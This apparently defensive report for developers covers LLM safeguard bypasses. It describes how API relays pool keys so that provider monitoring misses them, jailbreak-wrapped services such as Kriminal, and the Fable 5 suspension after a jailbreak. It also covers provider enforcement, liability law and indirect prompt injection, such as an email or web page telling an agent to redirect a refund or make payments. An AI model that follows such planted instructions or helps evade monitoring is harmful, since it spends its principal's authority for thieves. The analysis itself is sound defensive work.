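A reseller who paid the official price would lose money on every sale, so someone else has to bear the cost. Lenhard lists several ways in which relays arrange this, and Willison (2026), in a commentary on the investigation, describes the relays as pooling API keys from various sources. Who ends up paying depends on where the access came from:

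| How the relay gets access | Whose account the provider sees | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| Free-trial credit claimed through large numbers of new accounts | New customers with no history | The provider |
| Payments that the relay reverses after using the model | An apparently normal paying customer | The provider |
| Stolen payment cards | An apparently normal paying customer | The cardholder or bank at first, then perhaps the provider |
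| Prepaid cards with a fixed limit | An apparently normal paying customer | The provider, for any usage beyond the limit |
| Another company's chatbot | The developer of the chatbot | The developer |
| A stolen API key | The developer who owns the key | The developer, unless the provider waives the charge |

The chatbot route is the least obvious of these to a developer. Lenhard says that a relay can use any support chatbot without strict guardrails to reach the model for free. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot is meant for questions about deliveries but also answers questions about programming. A relay can sell those answers to programmers. At the price of the package above, the shop would pay $3,333 for usage that earned the relay about $60.

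Willison writes that he was already reluctant to open his own applications to the public for fear of large bills. He says this market makes him more cautious because so many people can now profit from finding an unprotected application. Lenhard also describes *denial of wallet* attacks, in which someone with no financial motive floods an application with requests to run up the bill.

The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks receive 3.6 million visits a month between them. There are also price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes that reward people for bringing in customers, and a directory that raffles off API keys every day. The evidence that the market exists is good, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* summarises a report by the think tank ChinaTalk that describes a similar network of vendors. The amount of traffic passing through the market is much less certain, because website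 visits don't measure customers or requests to a model, and Willison notes that the article's main source was a thread on a Chinese-language forum.

Most buyers seem to have fairly ordinary motives. According to Lenhard, the main attractions are low prices, access from places that the providers don't serve, and *distillation*, training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Most of these requests aren't the kind that a filter for weapons or malware is designed to block. But buyers who want help with a crime are hidden in the same way as the others.

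#### How pooling defeats account monitoring

A hypothetical example shows how a relay that mixes many people's requests affects account monitoring. Suppose the relay has 1,000 buyers, each sending 100 requests a day, and spreads their requests evenly over 50 accounts. Of these buyers, 999 are doing ordinary work and one is carrying out a break-in divided into small steps.

If the burglar used his own account, the provider would see his 100 related requests and nothing else. The relay spreads them across 50 accounts, each of which carries 2,000 requests a day, including two of his. A reviewer who read everything on one account would find two odd questions among 1,998 about homework, tax and software, and couldn't tell that the other 98 were on 49 other accounts.

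Penalties work badly too. If the provider suspends an account, the burglar continues on the remaining 49, while all 1,000 buyers lose a little capacity. Any warning email goes to the relay's operator, who has no reason to act on it. OpenAI's safety identifiers for end users don't help either, because a relay can leave them out.

The provider may still be able to detect a relay that pools many customers' requests. An account that handles thousands of unrelated subjects at all hours looks unlike most products, and a classifier can score each request separately. The provider may therefore find it easier to identify the relay than to work out which of the relay's customers is dangerous. But if the relay runs through the furniture shop's chatbot, it is the shop's account that looks suspicious.

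The buyers also take a risk. The security company SOCRadar reports that relay operators record every prompt and answer, and in nearly half of calls secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one requested. If the company behind the homework helper bought discounted access, it would be passing children's questions to an unknown operator. It also couldn't assume that the provider's filters were checking the answers, because the answers might come from a different provider's model.

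#### Where stolen keys come from

In the Storm-2139 case the keys came from public websites, but keys also leak from employees' computers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyses data that someone released on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. *Infostealers*, malicious programs that copy passwords and other login data, had gathered it from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta found dozens of valid API keys in plain text and thousands of still-valid session tokens for large technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a person logged in, so whoever copies it can often use the account without a password.

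Dozens of keys is a small number for nearly 6,000 machines, though Okta cautions that this one collection doesn't represent the whole market. Even so, a relay needs only a few keys, because one key can serve many buyers. Researchers cited in Sophos' *AI in the underground* saw a seller offering brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The advertisement shows that the seller expected demand, but not that the keys worked.

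Lenhard suspects that the problem will get worse for companies that build applications. As Anthropic and other providers verify customers' identities, relays will find it harder to open their own accounts, and he expects the abuse to move elsewhere. He calls this a hunch, but the reasoning is sound, because an existing customer's key or chatbot becomes more valuable when new accounts are harder to open.

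### Services that include the jailbreak

An ordinary relay sells access to a model with its safeguards in place. Other services add a jailbreak, so the buyer needs neither an account nor skill in writing prompts. In *Malla* (2024), Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University examined 212 malicious services built on language models. They identified eight models behind these services and collected 182 prompts that bypassed the safeguards of public APIs. Some services used open models that had no safeguards, and others sent jailbreak prompts to commercial models. The models in that study are now obsolete, but sellers still use both methods.

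Kriminal, a website that sells subscriptions to an AI system advertised as having no filters, appears to use a commercial model. ThreatDown, the business security arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, concluded in August 2026 that the system is a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model, which Kriminal denies. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that Kriminal's paid plans run from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. The site also advertises a mode for writing attack code and sells dossiers on people for under a dollar each.

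The best evidence of which model Kriminal uses is the code its website sends to every visitor's browser. The code names SpaceXAI's Grok as the main model for all conversations, next to a link to the page where SpaceXAI customers top up credit. Kriminal's operators had no reason to plant this, since it contradicts their advertising. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot which model it was, it also answered Grok, though it gave the version as Grok 4, while the code lists several forms of Grok 3. ThreatDown treats the chatbot's answer as only suggestive, because an operator can make a chatbot give any answer.

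The code also lists Claude as an option for long documents, but it doesn't show how Kriminal gets access. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that the chatbot confirmed its link to Grok but not to Claude. Kriminal might have its own Anthropic account, buy access from a relay or use someone's stolen key. It might also be advertising a model it can't supply.

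ThreatDown's article doesn't report how often Kriminal answers harmful requests, so its promise of no filters is unverified. ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools of its kind, but the service may be smaller than that suggests. Its homepage claimed only about 18,400 messages from 2,300 active users, an average of eight each. At ten cents a message, that would have brought in about $1,840 in total. These figures are Kriminal's own, so they are more likely to be too high than too low.

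The service makes business sense even if the jailbreak took some effort. In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, a newer model, cost about $58 in API fees for someone with the right toolkit. Few customers have that toolkit, but a seller needs to find only one working jailbreak and can spread the cost over every subscriber until SpaceXAI blocks it.

#### Who could stop it

ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because it depends on many legitimate suppliers, each of which sees only part of the operation. Its payment company sees a cryptocurrency payment but not what the customer bought, and the company that carries its web traffic can't tell what the traffic is for.

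This argument fits those suppliers better than it fits SpaceXAI. If ThreatDown is right, SpaceXAI's systems receive the text of every request sent to Grok, and ThreatDown found that Kriminal adds the same block of instructions to each of its requests to disable the safeguards. A provider that looked for that block could probably find the account, although Kriminal could then reword the block or open another account.

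SpaceXAI's rules forbid the service. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that Grok's acceptable use policy, updated five days before the research came out, bans both jailbreaking and reselling the model's output. When the article appeared on 19 August, neither SpaceXAI nor Anthropic had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts involved.

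Kriminal rents its model, and ThreatDown found that other services, including WormGPT and Xanthorox, also rely on legitimate technology companies. But criminals who don't need the strongest models can run an uncensored one on their own computers, which leaves no account for a provider to monitor. SiliconANGLE reports that in July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that their publishers had labelled as uncensored or something similar. People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Many of those people surely had harmless reasons, and the labels don't prove that the models will help with every request. Criminals who use a developer's account will mainly be those who want a better model than they can run themselves, or who want someone else to pay for it.

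### Victim, conduit or wrongdoer

In these cases, some developers have their keys stolen, some unknowingly give strangers free access to the model through their products, and some deliberately sell ways around the filters.

| Position | What the provider sees | Whose account it can act against |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Requests on the developer's key that never passed through the product | The developer's, until it traces the thief |
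| Conduit | Requests from the developer's own servers, with the developer's own system prompt | The developer's, because the strangers have no account with the provider |
| Wrongdoer | Requests that carry instructions to disable the safeguards | The wrongdoer's own, or that of a victim if the wrongdoer works through stolen keys |

A developer whose key was stolen has the best chance of proving innocence. The thief's requests usually lack the product's system prompt and may come from an unfamiliar country. The developer can also show the provider that these requests are missing from the product's own logs. The provider still has to disable the stolen key at once, because that is the only way to stop the thief, but this also stops the developer's product from working. The consequences of a bypass can also include suspension of the whole account and liability for the harm.

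A conduit has a weaker defense because nothing was stolen. Suppose the homework helper lets anyone ask questions without logging in. It normally sends 2,000 requests a day, and a relay adds 18,000 more. The provider sees all 20,000 coming from the same company, through the same servers and with the same instructions about helping children. Only the developer could notice that nine-tenths of the requests are for help with accounting software. If the product required a login and sent the provider a code for each user, the extra requests would be linked to a few users with implausibly high activity. Without logins, the developer can only claim that the requests came from someone else, as a guilty developer would also do.

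Whether a developer is a conduit or a wrongdoer also depends on what it knows. A company is no longer an unwitting conduit if it discovers that someone is relaying requests through its application and lets them continue because its investors like the visitor numbers.

Honest companies can also end up sending requests that resemble a criminal's. For example, a firm might build a reference tool for poison-control nurses on a model that keeps refusing questions about toxic doses. An impatient programmer might then add a line to the system prompt telling the model to disregard its safety rules. This would help the nurses for a while, but every request would now contain the kind of instruction that ThreatDown found in Kriminal's requests. The provider would see only the text and the account, not the firm's lack of criminal intent. If the firm applied for looser filters instead, the provider would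 at least know who was asking and why.

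## What can a bypass cost a company that builds on the model?

A bypass can harm a developer even when it didn't involve the developer's product. In June 2026, after researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's filters, every customer lost access to the model for more than two weeks. A provider can also suspend an individual developer because of what its users typed. A person harmed by a product's output can demand compensation from the company that sells the product.

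### How Fable 5 disappeared

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot, its programming assistant, the same day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called Trump administration officials on Thursday night about a report in which its researchers got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

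At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5.

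Buying the model through another company did not protect developers from losing access. In a notice copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot. Anthropic's other models kept working on both services.

The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Amazon's customers had little or no extra wait, since Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working there that day. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day, in a post that TraeAI reproduces. *Fable’s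 Return and Fallout* reports that access through Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry returned soon afterwards. Customers were without Fable 5 for at least 18 days, though some press reports called this a two-week ban.

The damage to a developer depended mainly on whether its product could run on another model. Copilot's users could choose Claude Opus 4.8 and keep working with a somewhat weaker assistant. A company whose product relied on long tasks that only Fable 5 could complete had no equivalent Anthropic model to switch to.

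Developers also had little prospect of compensation. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from an archive of companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that excludes liability for any loss a service suspension causes a customer. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that most AI providers' contracts contain broad rights to suspend service for regulatory reasons, and advises customers to check what remedies they have.

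The developer may make less cautious promises to its own customers. Suppose a company sells a code review tool to 200 businesses for $500 a month each and advertises Fable 5 by name. If it refunds them for 18 days out of 30, it loses $60,000. Under the quoted clause, it can't pass that loss on to Anthropic.

### Did the bypass justify the order?

Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same work to weaker models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin and gave attackers nothing new. It later added this kind of comparison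 with weaker models to its severity scale.

Officials were more concerned about the model behind the filters. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of the standard set by Mythos. On this view, even a bypass that yields something trivial matters, because it shows that the filter can fail, and the next failure may expose more. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer this argument, because it covers only what one technique obtained, and a better one might obtain more.

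Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards as they were before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI also failed to find a universal jailbreak in July, which is independent evidence that the safeguards are strong, but only for the repaired version.

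Officials may have had another reason. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same technique. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised the suspicion and that the company blocks access from China. Without the evidence, outsiders can't give the suspicion much weight.

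The two sides also disagree about how the talks went. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and another source accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and wouldn't explain the threat.

Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in the disclosure of software flaws. After reading it, she argued in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had obtained only the help that defenders need every day, and that this shouldn't count as a bypass. Anthropic did count it as a jailbreak, but a minor one. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents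 a unique threat* summarises their main argument that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. The signatories know the field, but Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the report, so their letter is better evidence about models in general than about Amazon's finding.

Other critics objected to the order itself. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, who favours export controls on advanced AI, told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadian and British staff at Anthropic from doing research (the Reuters report appears in The Straits Times as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that some restrictions may be justified but wanted clear rules and consistent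 standards.

Mishcon de Reya also criticized Anthropic for describing Mythos-class models as dangerous enough to need exceptional precautions, then defending itself by saying that ordinary models could do what Fable 5 had done. The two claims are compatible if the technique never gave access to the dangerous abilities, as Anthropic maintains. But a company that publicly describes its product as dangerous should expect a government to take a reported flaw in its safeguards seriously.

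None of the parties was disinterested:

| Party | Position | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The finding was minor and didn't justify a recall | Sales of its newest model; it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public |
| Amazon | Reported the bypass, but won't discuss its advice to governments | A major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models, so the order cost Amazon money too |
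| US administration | The model's abilities made a bypass a national security risk | Responsible for national security, but in dispute with Anthropic since it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude |
| Moussouris | The researchers obtained ordinary defensive help | Runs a company that helps others manage software flaws; also advises the Commerce Department, which issued the order |

According to Mishcon de Reya, a federal judge had already found that an earlier government measure against Anthropic appeared designed to punish the company. That makes it reasonable to ask about the motive for the June order, but it doesn't prove that the motive was bad. Amazon's role is also unclear. Politico, citing one source, reported that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon may not have started the affair.

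On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about the reported technique. It named the models that reproduced the results, and an outside expert who read the report agreed with Anthropic, though Anthropic chose that expert. Developers lost access to the model before any outsider had published an assessment, so even good arguments from Anthropic could not help them that weekend.

### The repair and its price

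Anthropic worked with the government on the classifier described earlier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier detects the reported kind of request but doesn't remove Fable 5's ability to find the same vulnerabilities. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but she was right that this would have a drawback, which was more false alarms in ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that the model was more restricted than before its suspension. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms, and Fable 5.1 later had fewer.

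Developers can expect other sudden changes of this kind. Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. A filter built in a hurry will probably make more mistakes than one refined over weeks. The homework helper might therefore suddenly stop answering harmless chemistry questions because of a jailbreak that none of its pupils has heard of.

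The government may also intervene again. CyberScoop attributes the lifting of the controls to an agreement with the Commerce Department. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration, and OpenAI had to give the government a preview of GPT-5.6 before its wider release. Earlier checks might prevent another sudden recall, since the government could raise objections before customers depend on a model, but they could also delay a model that a developer has planned its next product around.

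### When the provider acts against the developer

The Fable 5 order affected all customers equally, but ordinary enforcement targets a single account. The developer who holds that account may have done nothing worse than fail to notice that a user was bypassing the filters.

If Anthropic suspects a violation of its *Usage Policy*, which also binds a developer's end users, it may warn the customer or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. It doesn't promise to warn them first. It does say that a blocked request doesn't by itself indicate a violation, so a developer shouldn't lose their account just because many of their product's requests are blocked by mistake. The current version of the policy dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

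Some of the rules can catch a well-meaning developer:

- Nobody may deliberately bypass Anthropic's safeguards without its prior authorisation. A developer who wants to attack its own product to find weaknesses should therefore ask first.
- Nobody may give access to a person whom Anthropic has banned. A developer usually can't know who those people are, but it can at least keep out users whom Anthropic has blocked in its own product.
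- Nobody may resell or relay access through unauthorised means. The furniture shop whose chatbot supplies strangers with free programming help didn't intend this, but it would have trouble explaining why it let the traffic continue after noticing it.

Companies whose products help make important decisions have additional duties. If a lender uses Claude to recommend whether to approve a loan, a qualified person must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it, and the lender must tell the applicant that it used AI. Anthropic also requires equipment that could hurt someone to have safety limits that don't depend on the model's output. These rules also reduce the harm a bypass can do. An applicant who tricks the model into recommending a loan still has to get past the reviewer, and a machine that receives a manipulated instruction is still subject to a fixed speed limit.

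OpenAI describes its penalties in more detail than Anthropic. They depend on the subject and on whether the developer sends safety identifiers for its end users:

| Provider and subject | What leads to action | Who loses access | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, high-risk requests to GPT-5 | Repeated requests that continue after a warning, usually for seven days | The whole organisation | Contact with OpenAI |
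| OpenAI, one end user's biology or chemistry requests | A violation that OpenAI is highly confident about | The end user behind the identifier | None at present, because OpenAI can't unblock an individual identifier |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Suspicious activity above a threshold | One end user, if the developer sends identifiers; otherwise possibly the whole organisation | Contact with support, for anyone who needs access back before the seven days are over |
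| Anthropic, any subject | A suspected violation of the *Usage Policy* | The customer, to a degree that Anthropic decides | An appeal form |

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* promises human review and warnings before OpenAI cuts off a single identified user for suspicious hacking activity. Suppose 5,000 pupils use the homework helper, and one pupil's older brother, who isn't a customer, borrows her login to ask for help breaking into a school network. If the company sends user identifiers, OpenAI can block that login. If it doesn't, OpenAI may cut off the company, and all 5,000 pupils would lose their homework help.

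One drawback of identifiers is that OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual one, so a pupil it wrongly blocks over a chemistry question has no official way to regain access. The developer could assign her a new code, but OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. To OpenAI, a developer who corrects a mistake this way looks the same as one who helps an offender return, so it would be wise to get OpenAI's agreement first and record the reasons.

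Zero data retention doesn't exempt a developer from these penalties. For customers with that arrangement, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests about cybersecurity, sometimes after the answer has begun.

An appeal may take longer than a business can wait. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts. The company complained publicly that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through a Google form. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic restored the service and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. Other users said they had been submitting the same form for months without success. Those claims are unverified, and people whose appeals succeed quickly have little reason to post about it. Still, a developer can't assume that a person at the provider will review its case the same day.

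When OpenAI permanently closes an account, it sends an email with an appeal link and offers a separate form to anyone who can't open it. OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself lead to closure. In an appeal, the developer will need logs showing which user sent the requests and what the developer did about them.

Some output can also bring in the police. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities, along with cases where a child may be in imminent danger. A developer who discovers such material in its product should get legal advice at once instead of quietly deleting the account, because it may have its own duty to report and the records may be evidence.

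### What the law already settles

A provider's terms determine who loses access to the model, but not who has to compensate someone outside the contract for a harmful answer. That depends on the country, the kind of harm, and whether the claimant relied on the answer or someone else used it against them.

Companies have had little success in blaming the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and awarded the man about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

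The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't involve a bypass. The customer had asked an honest question and reasonably relied on the answer, and his claim required that reliance. Someone who manipulated the chatbot into promising a free flight would find it much harder to show reasonable reliance. The ruling is therefore a better guide to a company's liability for its product's ordinary mistakes than to its liability for jailbreaks.

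California has put part of the same principle into a statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame, so a developer could point to the person who carried out a bypass. But it would struggle to call jailbreaks in general unforeseeable when its provider has publicly predicted them.

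#### The division of duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act regulates companies according to their role. Under the Act, the company that makes a general-purpose model is the provider of that model. A company that puts an AI product on the market under its own name is also a provider, but of an AI *system*, even if it rents the model. The homework company is therefore a provider, and a school that uses its product is a deployer.

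The model's maker must document the model and give companies that build on it the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The product maker still has its own duties. The homework company must make sure pupils know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. If it added a feature that grades pupils' exams, the product could count as high-risk and would then need risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has postponed those high-risk duties until December 2027 or later.

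The AI Act also bans some practices. From 2 December 2026, the bans include AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented, and child sexual abuse material. The bans apply to companies that put a system on the EU market or into service, including companies based elsewhere, and to organisations that use one professionally. They don't cover a private person who makes such an image at home, though that person may be committing a crime under national law.

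The ban still applies to developers who rent a model from another company. A business that sells an app for removing the clothes from photographs of real people is an obvious target. A clothing shop is a harder case if its app lets customers see themselves in a new coat and a teenager gets round the filters to make a nude image of a classmate. The shop never offered the app for that purpose, but it did put the system on the market. No court has yet had time to decide how much protection such a shop should have built in. Records of its own precautions would help the shop far more than a general assurance that its provider filters images.

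Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A small company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore face a fine of up to €140,000. The fine goes to the state, so the classmate would have to bring a separate claim for compensation.

### What courts have not decided

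Courts have said much less about how to divide responsibility among the product's maker, the model's maker and the person who carried out a bypass.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which she alleged had supplied part of the underlying technology. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. At that stage, a judge asks only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether either company was liable. The ruling shows that a model's supplier may have to defend itself alongside the product's maker, but it doesn't show how a court would split damages between them.

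*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, concerns bypasses more directly. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide blame ChatGPT's design for his death. OpenAI argued in its defence, among other things, that their son had misused the product and that its terms forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. These are the parties' arguments, not court findings. If courts accept this defence, developers could write similar terms for their own users. The defence would probably help a company that serves professional programmers more than one that serves ten-year-olds, who can't be expected to read or follow a contract.

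New EU rules on defective products may weaken that defence. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the company's liability to the injured person isn't reduced, so in principle a developer whose product had a defective safeguard couldn't escape a claim by blaming the person who exploited it.

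It is less clear whether a harmful answer counts as a product defect. The directive's introductory text excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book. A claimant might argue that the defect is the missing safeguard, not the text, while the company would reply that the text alone caused the harm. The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. A company that loses money because a supplier's assistant misled it would have to rely on its contract or ordinary negligence law.

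## Why do the filters protect less when the application can act?

Most of the harm described so far comes from something a person reads. Developers increasingly give models *tools*, functions that let them look up information or take actions such as cancelling a booking or paying out money. A provider's classifier scores how harmful text is. An application with tools also needs a check on whether each action is authorised, which depends on who is asking, what they bought and what the company has agreed to. The provider doesn't have these facts, and many of them never appear in the text.

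### A refund to the wrong card

Suppose the furniture shop replaces its chatbot with a support assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The system prompt instructs the model to refund returned goods to the card used to buy them. A customer returns a €600 table. The next morning, the assistant receives an email that quotes her order number and instructs it to send the money to a different card.

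The model can move money only by writing a short structured request, which the shop's own software carries out. The request names the refund tool, the order, the amount and the card. If the model follows the instructions in the email, the request contains the new card number and €600 goes to whoever holds that card.

This contains nothing for a harm filter to detect. The email mentions a table and a card, and the tool request looks like any other refund. Claude Fable's filters are strictest on biology and cybersecurity, which have nothing to do with refunds. Anthropic prohibits fraud, but nothing in the email shows that it is fraudulent. The customer could have written the same words because her old card had expired, and no classifier that sees only the text can tell the two cases apart.

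In this case a thief wrote the email, having found the order number on a discarded delivery note. He has no authority over the order. Even the real customer may only ask for her money back, since the shop's rule doesn't let her choose the card. The assistant, however, has the shop's authority to pay, and it used that authority on the thief's behalf. Several components handled the request, and some of them could have known better:

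| Component | What it has to go on | Could it have stopped the refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's classifiers | The text of the email and of the tool request | No, because both look ordinary |
| Model | The shop's rule and the email, joined into one text | Perhaps, if it notices the conflict and follows the rule |
| Mail system | The sender's address | Sometimes, by comparing it with the address on the order; this fails if the thief has broken into the customer's mailbox |
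| Refund tool | The order database, if the developer connects the two | Yes, by refusing any card except the one that paid |
| Support employee | The order record and a telephone | Yes, but it takes time |

The developer controls the last three. A provider could check the card only if the shop sent its order records with every request, and the provider would also have to learn the refund rules of every shop it serves.

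### Attackers who never use the product

The thief's email is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrived in content the model read. He didn't need an account with the shop or the provider, so the provider can't suspend him. If the shop sends a safety identifier, it will point to the customer or employee the assistant was working for.

Some attackers leave instructions on a web page and wait for an AI agent to read them, without ever contacting the company. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint found many such pages. Some were pranks, such as instructions to change the agent's tone of voice. Others contained instructions to delete files, reveal API keys or pay money. Google, which scanned an archive of the public web, counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than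 in November 2025. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported sites that tried to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). These findings show that people are trying to make agents pay them, but not that any agent has done so.

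The harm a web page can do depends on what actions the application reading it can take. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, but a high-impact target if it can send email or process payments. If the furniture shop's assistant could only draft replies, the thief's email would have produced a strange draft that an employee could decide not to send.

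### Why the fix for databases doesn't carry over

Web developers have faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a name. A vulnerable program pastes that text into its own command, and the database executes both. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command.

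In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no equivalent remedy exists for language models. A model receives the system prompt and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. It has no separate input for text that it must never treat as instructions. Providers can train a model to prioritise the developer's instructions, and developers can mark outside text as data. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can still influence what the model treats as an instruction.

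David C prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, since they can't eliminate the risk. He also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

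His argument doesn't show that attacks must succeed often. A model could in principle become so good at recognising planted instructions that the remaining risk hardly mattered for a furniture shop. But the developer would know this only from tests, whereas a parameterised query is safe even against attacks nobody has tried yet, because of how the database works.

OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the attacks to consider when building on language models. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and few developers had protected them.

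### How often injections succeed

Success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, so a rate means little without that number. Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July figures below from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, except the Fable 5 figure, which appears in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The December figures come from iAfrica's report on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

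| Model | Published | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | December 2026 | 94.3% |

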